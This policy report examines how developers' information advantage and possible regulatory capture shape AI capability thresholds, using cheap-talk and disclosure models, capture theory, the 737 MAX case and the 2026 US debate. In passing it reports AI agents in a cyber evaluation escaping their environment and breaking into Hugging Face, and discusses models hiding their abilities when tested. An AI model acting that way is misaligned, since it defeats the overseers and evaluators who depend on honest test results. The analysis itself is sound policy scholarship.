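# Information asymmetry and regulatory capture in setting AI capability thresholds

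## What a regulator needs to know to set a capability threshold, and who holds it

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model triggers extra safeguards, limits or a halt. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written such thresholds for themselves. A government that wants to write its own faces an information asymmetry, because developers know relevant facts that it cannot easily check, including how their models did in testing, which safeguards failed and what the safeguards cost. If developers use that advantage to shift the threshold towards their own interests and away from the public's, the result is a form of regulatory capture.

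In September 2026 a White House official was relaxed about this dependence, telling the news site Axios that companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires of them (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The official said the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want" and are free to throttle their own models if they find the situation dire. Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House official was talking about AI oversight in general. When a government sets a capability threshold, companies have the most expertise on some of the facts it needs, but not on others.

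### What a threshold consists of

For cyber attacks, a government might set the threshold at the ability to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write an attack that exploits it, without human help. A developer could release a model below the threshold to anyone, but would have to add safeguards before releasing one above it. These might include training the model to refuse requests for attacks, filtering out misuse, restricting who gets access, or tightening security to prevent theft of the model.

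Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. A model that fails when asked once, in plain words, may succeed when given a debugger, a hundred attempts and some extra training on hacking problems. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra training or repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do in a test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal for regulation, lists several techniques that raise the performance of a finished model, including training it further on task-specific data, telling it to reason step by step, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, and using a model to search for the best prompts. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not do the task with the methods tried, not that it cannot do it.

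*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as developer policies that already tie stronger security and deployment controls to levels of capability. Governments have mostly based their thresholds on training compute instead. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

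Computing power appeals to regulators who don't want to rely on a company's word. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that large training runs use scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track from outside, and that the size of a run roughly predicts how good the model will be. It also warns that this link is weakening, because developers have begun to get better results by letting models "reason" for longer when they answer, which adds ability without a bigger initial training run. A regulator concerned about attacks on software then has to measure a model's ability to carry them out, and it needs the developer's cooperation to do so.

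### Four kinds of fact

To set the threshold in the cyber example and decide what should happen when a model crosses it, officials need to know what models can do, how much real-world harm that ability would cause, how well the safeguards hold, and what the safeguards cost. Different people hold these facts, and checking them takes different resources.

Developers hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do. They have the model, its earlier versions, the test records and the computers to run more tests, while outsiders may not know that the model exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. The law can make this worse when a regulator needs facts such as training compute and capabilities to establish its authority over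 a system, but has no power to demand those facts until it has established that authority.

Checking takes access, computing power and skilled people. The investigation of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, gives some idea of the cost. AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their closed environment and broke into the platform's infrastructure. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then produced a 91-page report on the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told a panel in September that the two organisations had worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models that OpenAI had supplied. Frazier worried that soon only people with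 their own supply of computing power will be able to hold the laboratories to account. This is one panellist's account of one investigation, and a threshold test would be a narrower job, but it would still need the same three things. The company under examination fully controls the access and can subsidise the computing.

Testers also need to see every step an AI agent takes. A November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, quoted Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, on an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the booking is right can miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. A cyber test therefore requires complete logs, which developers have and outsiders must ask for. According to the same story, companies can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. Skilled people are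 also scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the companies.

Companies often lack the information to judge how dangerous a capability is in the world. Anderljung and colleagues recounted an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. The experiment showed what the system could generate, but it takes chemical weapons specialists to judge which of those molecules somebody could make, store and spread, and much of their expertise is in government. Anderljung and colleagues also pointed out that automated discovery of software flaws might help defenders more than attackers,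 provided the defenders find and patch flaws faster than the attackers exploit them. A developer can measure how many flaws its model finds, but it is much less well placed to know how fast hospitals and power companies install patches, or what hostile intelligence services can already do without AI.

In a case from late 2026, AI companies made discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital communications secret, and the government judged the hazard. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House reiterated "the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders who want to check such a judgement may need security clearances more than computing power, and a developer that sets its own threshold for weapons has to guess at part of the hazard.

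A developer knows how its safeguards work, where they failed in testing and what misuse its monitoring has caught. Outsiders can learn some of this by attacking the safeguards themselves. Anyone with an account can try to talk a public model out of its refusals, and people have regularly succeeded. Some failures are also public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up the trained system, only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Outside attacks can prove that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or gave up early. Outsiders also can't tell from the public product whether a company could stop a thief from copying its most capable model. Finding out requires an inspection, with the company's cooperation, by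 people who understand both computer security and AI.

A regulator also needs to know what a threshold would cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) holds that thresholds should balance the reduction of risk against the room they leave for beneficial innovation, which requires some estimate of what is lost. Developers lose engineers' time, spend computing power on filters and release their models later. Customers lose too, because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of a model also blocks some harmless ones. For example, a filter that refuses to write cyberattacks may also refuse a security team that wants to test its own systems. The company has the records of its spending and its customers' complaints. An outside laboratory can measure how often a filter turns away honest users, if it gets enough access to run the filter, but it cannot measure lost sales. To estimate those, a regulator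 needs accountants and the right to inspect the company's books. It can also compare the claims of several developers, which is useful as long as they have not coordinated them beforehand.

The developer does not always know what its model can do. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and they quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that if a model can recognise a test and conceal its abilities, the usual remedy for information asymmetry, making the better-informed party disclose, becomes much less effective because the developer's own records would be misleading. How far current models do this is an empirical question. A regulator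 should still distinguish between a company that does not disclose what it knows and a company that does not know. Disclosure duties help with the first problem, while the second calls for more and better testing, whoever does it.

### The bodies and laws in question

Several public bodies and statutes try to close parts of this gap.

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers.
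- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the unit of the US Commerce Department that, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities; its name was CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that.
- The EU AI Office is the European body to which developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents under the AI Act.
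- California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but has no registration duty.
- New York's RAISE Act contains a similar reporting duty and also makes large developers file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there.
- Illinois has a frontier AI law as well; Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, named it among the states where most American action on AI is happening, in the panel that Broadband Breakfast covered.

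### Why the early proposals relied on the developers

In an early proposal for regulating frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) accepted that regulators would depend on industry, but with conditions. They proposed that developers, academics and civil society pilot safety practices that could grow into standards and eventually into law. They noted that regulators commonly draw on private-sector expertise and resources, and that industry schemes could build the machinery formal regulation would later need. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though the paper states that authorship implied no endorsement by anyone's employer. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient. They warned that information asymmetries are more likely to lead to capture when a regulator lacks expertise, and that even an expert regulator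 can end up strengthening incumbents. To reduce these risks, they suggested bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, using independent experts, reassessing rules regularly, rotating officials between posts, and making former regulators wait before working for companies they oversaw.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case a year later, in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommended that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and let developers work out how to comply while regulators and third parties watch closely. One reason was that frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay far more than anyone else and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models. Another was that many safety practices were so new that a detailed rule might lock in a bad one. They also argued that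 it is easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices from outside.

They assumed that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest, since the market pushes them to underinvest in safety. They found it unclear what kind of regulation this supports. It might favour strict rules, because companies cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, or principles, because companies will game any rule. To address the information asymmetry, they proposed that companies bear the burden of developing safe practices while regulators extract expertise and information from them, possibly by permanently stationing officials in the developers' offices. That requires a collaborative relationship, and in the same passage they told regulators to watch for capture by industry and to build up their own expertise.

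A capability threshold does not fit this scheme well. Schuett and colleagues gave a list of forbidden capabilities as an example of the rules-heavy alternative, which they thought suitable once adequate safety measures exist and people other than the developers can improve on them. In 2024 they thought these conditions had not yet been met. Their claim that judging is easier than specifying is also truer in some cases than in others. An official can read a company's argument that its model is below the cyber threshold and find a flaw in the logic. But if the tests were weak, for example because nobody gave the model a debugger, the argument may still seem sound. The official will then catch the problem only with access to the model or the logs and a colleague who knows what to try.

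So the case for relying on developers depended heavily on its third recommendation, that governments "urgently build up regulatory capacity". In the United States this has gone badly. La Nación reported that by November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader, had about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry.

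## How private information moves a threshold: a worked model

Suppose a regulator has no testing laboratory and must ask the developer where a threshold should go. The developer knows the answer but would prefer a somewhat higher threshold, which would let it release more models without extra safeguards. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis of this problem, studies what a decision-maker can learn from an expert who has a stake in the decision.

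### The set-up

In the cyber example, capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, an AI model is no more use to an attacker than a search engine, and at 1 it can break into a well-defended network without help. The right threshold, *t*, is the point on this scale at which a fully informed regulator acting for the public would require safeguards. The developer knows *t*, but the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

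The regulator wants to set the threshold at *t*, and the developer wants it at *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual threshold and the one it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The regulator knows *b*. The developer can say anything without penalty, and the regulator cannot check it; economists call this cheap talk. The regulator can't commit in advance to a rule for using the advice, so it hears the message and then sets the threshold that looks best to it.

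### Why the regulator cannot believe a precise number

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the right threshold is 0.4. If the regulator believes whatever the developer reports, the developer says 0.5 and gets the threshold it wants. But the regulator knows about the bias, so it subtracts 0.1 from the report. The developer then says 0.6. If the regulator subtracts 0.2, the developer says 0.7. Whatever discount the regulator uses, the developer adds that much and another 0.1, so the regulator can't learn the right threshold from a precise number.

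Vague statements can still be credible, because the developer cannot distort them slightly. Suppose the developer can say only that the threshold should be "low" or "high", and the regulator sets a different threshold for each answer. A developer that knows *t* is very low would like a slightly looser rule, but saying "high" would get it a far looser one than it wants, so it is better off saying "low".

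The split between the two messages, *s*, follows from this. If the developer says "low" whenever *t* is below *s*, a regulator that hears "low" knows that *t* lies between 0 and *s*, and its best choice is the midpoint, *s*/2. After "high", its best choice is (1 + *s*)/2. A developer whose *t* is exactly *s* must be indifferent between the two, or developers close to the split would change their message. That developer wants *s* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two thresholds:

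*s* + *b* = ½ [*s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2], which gives *s* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the split comes at 0.3 and the regulator sets the threshold at 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with *t* at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A developer with *t* at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that the threshold should be low.

Three messages don't fit on the scale when *b* is 0.1. The same indifference condition at every split makes each interval 4*b* wider than the one below it (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT), so the three widths would be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), advice is a report of which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono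 and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

### What the advice is worth

With no advice, the regulator would put the threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the expected squared error falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, so even this crude advice removes more than 60% of it. The table gives the same calculation for other biases, assuming the two sides settle on the most informative messages available.

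| Developer's bias | Usable messages | Thresholds the regulator sets | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 the formula puts the split at 0. Every developer, however low its *t*, then says "high", so the answer tells the regulator nothing. Even at smaller biases advice may not help, because there is always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the developer and the developer, knowing this, says nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative outcome, and Wolitzky cites later work that gives this some formal support.

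With *b* at 0.1, the regulator sets the threshold at 0.15 three times in ten and at 0.65 seven times in ten. The average is 0.5, the same as the average of *t*, so the developer's bias does not raise the threshold on average. It does make the threshold follow *t* less closely. The regulator sets 0.65 whether the right answer is 0.35, which makes the threshold too lax, or 0.95, which makes it too strict. The developer also does worse, with an expected loss of about 0.041, against 0.01 if the regulator could rely on its reports, so even a biased developer has some reason to want outside checks.

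More awkwardly, the regulator would do better still by letting the developer decide. If it adopted the developer's number, the threshold would be 0.1 too high every time, for a squared error of 0.01, a third of the error from listening sceptically. In this example, deferring works better than listening for any bias up to about 0.3, and beyond that the regulator does better to set 0.5 and ignore the developer. This is a real argument for letting developers write their own thresholds, but it rests on the squared loss, which treats a threshold that is too high as no worse than one that is too low by the same amount. That is hard to accept for a capability that could help someone kill thousands of people. Deferring also shifts every threshold in the company's favour, whereas the sceptical regulator may err in either direction.

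A scale with a few broad levels might keep a developer honest, but only if the truth itself comes in steps. Wolitzky works through an example in which the truth can take only four values, a quarter apart. With a bias of 3/16, a developer at the bottom value claims to be one step up, because that lands it within 1/16 of what it wants. With a bias below 1/8, half a step, the developer tells the truth, because the same exaggeration would overshoot by more than honesty falls short. Real capabilities fall between levels, so a developer near a boundary can round in its own favour.

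### Evidence the regulator can check

Developers can also hand over test logs. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into two families. In cheap-talk models the expert can say anything, and in models of verifiable disclosure the expert can keep quiet but cannot lie. The second family began with two papers from 1981, which reached a much more encouraging conclusion.

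Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or say that a box contains "at least" some number, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games. One of his examples is a regulated firm trying to sway a regulator, whose attitude in equilibrium is "extreme skepticism".

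Suppose a regulator is setting a capability threshold, and a developer has tested its model on a set of cyber attacks. The model completed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them, each equally likely, and the developer wants the regulator to believe the score is low. If the regulator read silence as an average result, 40%, developers with scores of 10% and 30% would publish to distinguish themselves. Only developers with 50% or 70% would then stay silent, an average of 60%, so the developer with 50% would publish too. The regulator could then infer that a silent developer had scored 70%. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, the regulator would need only a law against lying, not a duty to disclose.

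Grossman stated that this requires buyers to be able to verify a claim with no effort or expense, and sellers to be able to communicate it with little. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its safeguards are robust is more like the doctor's claim. A detailed account of the testing, with every prompt, tool and failed attempt, is checkable in principle but takes skilled people a long time to read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable items. The buyer, knowing this, assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A regulator with time to read ten of fifty test reports should expect the developer to submit the ten most reassuring.

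### When the regulator cannot tell whether anyone ran the test

Milgrom also admitted that the buyer in his model could verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which is an extreme assumption. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offered two theories of why company managers withhold information that would not help competitors. In one, investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information to disclose, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

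Even a small doubt about whether a developer ran the test has a large effect. Suppose a model's score on the attack test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. A silent developer may now have no result, so the regulator cannot assume the worst. In equilibrium, the cut-off is a score of about 59%. Developers with lower scores publish them, developers with higher scores say nothing, and the regulator treats every silent developer as if its score were 59%. The hidden scores average 79%. If *p* is the probability that the developer has no result, the cut-off is 1/(1 + √*p*). When *p* is 0.1, developers still hide the worst 24% of results, and when *p* is 0.01, they hide the worst 9%.

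So far we have assumed that chance determines whether the developer has a result, but in practice the developer decides whether to test. A developer that can test in secret and hide a bad score loses little by testing, though the test creates records that a court or former employee may later reveal. The incentive not to test is stronger if the law requires developers to hand over every result they hold. Suppose that, under such a law, safeguards apply once the regulator's estimate of the score passes 70%. The regulator estimates an untested model's score at 50%, the average, so no safeguards apply. Testing cannot improve the developer's position and has a 30% chance of triggering the safeguards, so a developer that cares only about avoiding them will not test. A regulator can reverse the incentive by treating an untested model as above the threshold, provided it can tell a serious test from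 a weak one.

Cheap talk gives the developer another reason to stay ignorant. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to experts who choose how much costly information to gather before they advise, and mentions lobbyists studying regulation as an example. In the example with two messages, a developer needs to know only whether *t* is above or below 0.3. If it will use the answer only to advise the regulator, it has no reason to pay for a more exact one.

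### What these models leave out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator knows how biased the developer is, and the developer knows *t*. A real regulator may not know the bias, because it depends partly on what safeguards cost, and the company holds those figures. A company that cannot judge how much harm a weapons capability would do doesn't know *t*, and has something to learn from the government.

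Grossman ruled out long-term relationships between buyer and seller so that the seller would have the greatest temptation to hide things. Frontier developers, however, are few and return to the same officials with every new AI model. A regulator that catches one exaggerating can discount everything it says afterwards, which should make developers more careful. But this depends on the truth coming out reasonably soon, and a threshold that is too high may do no visible harm for years. Lying can also carry direct costs, such as fines or a guilty conscience. Kartik's paper adds a cost of lying to the cheap-talk model, so it is the natural starting point for working out how large a penalty should be.

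Real regulators can also consult several companies. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the regulator asks two experts who both know the truth and, if their answers differ, makes a decision that both would hate. Neither expert then gains by misreporting while the other is honest. The scheme needs a scale that is wide compared with the experts' biases, and experts who know the same facts and don't coordinate their answers beforehand. But rival developers mostly know about their own models, and they may all want a higher threshold. Consulting opponents who want a lower threshold is a different remedy.

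Honest advice may be possible when the choice isn't along a single scale. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells, so the buyer can believe it when it says which is better. The chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. A developer that wants lighter rules overall might similarly give an honest answer about which of two safeguards works better, if they cost it the same. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because a slight preference for one good could come to determine the seller's advice. A developer will often have such a preference, since one safeguard is usually cheaper than the other.

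Finally, some developers may want stricter rules than the public interest requires, because they are unusually worried about the technology or because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals. A bias of −0.1 produces a mirror image of the example, in which the split moves to 0.7 and the regulator sets the threshold at 0.35 or 0.85. The expected error is the same as before. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of developer it faces is worse off, because it can't tell which direction to correct in.

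## What regulatory capture is and how to tell it from ordinary reliance

The regulator in the worked model wants the right threshold and misses it only because it lacks information. Regulatory capture is a different failure, in which officials end up serving the industry they oversee. The two are easy to confuse because a captured regulator and an honest but ill-informed one may both approve whatever the developer sends them.

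### How industries capture regulators

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) starts from industries that want regulation, because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves. It can pay subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products and keep out new competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. It usually outbids the public, because a rule that costs each customer a few dollars a year may be worth millions to each company. The companies therefore organise, while the customers may never find out about the rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and expects the largest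 technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A capability threshold shaped this way would demand safeguards that rich incumbents can afford but newcomers can't.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a legislature, an agency and a company. Only the company always knows its own costs, but the agency sometimes finds proof that they are low. The agency can give this proof to the legislature or hide it, but can't forge it. Without proof, the legislature pays the company as if its costs might be high. A low-cost company then makes extra profit, which it can share with an official who hid the proof, perhaps by offering them a job later.

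For a capability threshold, the proof might be a government test showing that a model has crossed it. Suppose this finding would cost the developer $100 million in delays, and each dollar the developer spends on favours is worth only 20 cents to the official, because favours have to look innocent. The developer can then offer favours worth up to $20 million to the official, so an honest report has to be worth more than that. No civil service pays such sums. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature therefore also reduces what the company gains from secrecy. If safeguards came in ten steps costing $10 million each, hiding a result that triggers one step would be worth at most $2 million to the official. Their model also predicts that an official under the developer's influence will hide only alarming results, because the developer wants reassuring ones published.

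Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how a company can capture an agency without hiding information, lying or bribing anyone. It explains that American agencies must consider every significant comment on a proposed rule, and that a court may strike the rule down if they ignore one. Little stops a company from filing as much as it likes. Grossman's and Milgrom's models rely on suspicion of companies that withhold information, so they don't help with a developer that sends 40,000 pages of test logs. The agency's staff spend their time reading, groups without paid experts drop out, and officials are left dealing with the only people who can follow the file.

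James Kwak (2013) studied banking regulators before the 2008 financial crisis and called what he found cultural capture. People tend to adopt the views of those they see as being on their own side, those they know socially, and those they think cleverer or more successful than themselves. A regulator may therefore sincerely come to see the industry's interest as the public's. This is very hard to prove, since an official in awe of bankers will say much the same things as one whom bankers have persuaded with good arguments.

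### What a charge of capture has to show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on this literature to define capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. A bad rule that officials devised on their own is therefore an ordinary mistake, and lobbying that produces a good rule is not capture even if the lobbyists were selfish.

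In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserve the term "capture" for regulation that an industry has repeatedly turned away from the public interest through its own intent and action. They thought scholars had been too quick to infer capture just because a rule suited somebody. Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, in terms others can dispute, and show that policy moved from there towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss add that capture comes in degrees. If lobbying by developers led to a threshold that was somewhat too high, that threshold might still prevent more harm than no threshold at all, and the remedy would be to correct it.

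For capability thresholds, the hardest part of identifying capture is saying what the public interest required. This is *t* in the worked model. Outsiders don't know it, and the developer may not either. People also disagree about the goals. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 aims for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

The worked model offers a partial solution to this problem. A sceptical regulator that listens to biased advice makes mistakes in both directions, and its thresholds are no higher on average than they should be. So if later tests and incidents show that an agency's thresholds were repeatedly too lax, poor information alone doesn't explain the pattern. The explanation may still be innocent, because an agency can openly decide to adopt the developers' numbers and accept their bias, as in the example where deferring worked better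 than listening sceptically.

To tell capture from ordinary reliance, an investigator has to look at how the agency behaved. An agency that relies on a company in the ordinary way checks a sample of what it receives, sometimes rules against the company in ways that hurt it, and changes its mind when new facts come out. Capture is a more likely explanation if the agency could have checked and chose not to, if managers overruled staff who had checked, or if the company's files show that it knew its account was wrong.

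### What people close to AI policy said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024 to learn how industry was influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. One was with a current congressional staff member, one with a former staff member, five with academics and researchers, and the rest with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. Nobody they approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels of influence, then asked which mattered most and requested examples.

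Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, industry's hold on academic research in 10, and information management in 9. The information management that interviewees described was mostly companies withholding facts about their models and how they had built them. Seven interviewees raised status, and one said that executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. Only one interviewee mentioned the kind of flood of information that Wagner described, and none thought that regulators identified with AI companies as Kwak's regulators had identified with banks.

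Some of the examples directly concern thresholds. Interviewees worried that developers who publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for the law. One interviewee described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet succeeded commercially with their products, so they weren't aiming to use regulation to keep competitors out. The other thought barriers to entry hardly mattered in an industry with billion-dollar training runs. Most interviewees did not believe American policy was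 already captured.

The counts record which channels came up in conversation but can't show whether any of them worked. The researchers did not choose participants at random, and the table may have influenced what they said. One reason for doubting the moat theory has also weakened. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was profitable and preparing to go public.

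### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work under the supervision of a few dozen FAA staff. In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS did this wrongly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

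Boeing's early safety documents said its MCAS software could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. In a 2021 report, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that limits in the process had left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. These facts alone show only that the FAA relied on Boeing and that the reliance failed. The outcome was against the public interest, but an out-of-date document doesn't show that Boeing set out to distort the FAA's decision.

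The decision on pilot training looks worse. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required them. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements about the change to MCAS. The group left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals then left it out too. A jury acquitted the only pilot charged. Boeing had a motive, its employees acted, and the action had an effect, so this comes close to Carpenter's standard. But the FAA group might well have decided differently had it known the truth, so it was deceived more than captured. Wei and colleagues' definition covers both, because it includes influence over what officials know.

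The best evidence that the FAA favored Boeing comes from decisions in which it did have the facts. A House committee's final report in 2020 described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists in disputes about protecting the MAX's rudder cables and protecting the 787 from lightning. Industry also lobbied for a law that expanded the use of company staff in certification, but Congress passed it in October 2018, so it can't explain the FAA's certification of the MAX in 2017.

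An investigator of an AI threshold would want the same records, to learn which version of the model the official report described, what the developer knew by then, and what happened to staff who disagreed with it. The version matters because developers often keep training a model and giving it new tools after the first tests, much as Boeing kept changing MCAS.

### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a training-compute threshold for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei has also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for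 a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, thinks this would end in capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in August that the FINRA idea was a new government regulator in disguise, and that AI models would have to wait for approval like drivers at an American licensing office. In September, after Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down together, Sacks replied in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he accuses the companies of wanting an approval process that overrides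 product liability, friendly evaluators to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier, and an antitrust exemption so that they can form a cartel.

Other critics explain how the rules would favour incumbents. In Townhall, the columnist Erick Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot, while liability grows with the harm a product does. (Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column.) The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance, argues that developers can use their information advantage to influence how the law sorts companies into categories, so that others bear the costs. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but compares them to the Baptists who campaigned against alcohol and so helped the bootleggers who sold it illegally.

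President Trump's intuition about regulation and industry is the opposite of Stigler's. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, recounts that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek rules whose burden falls on others.

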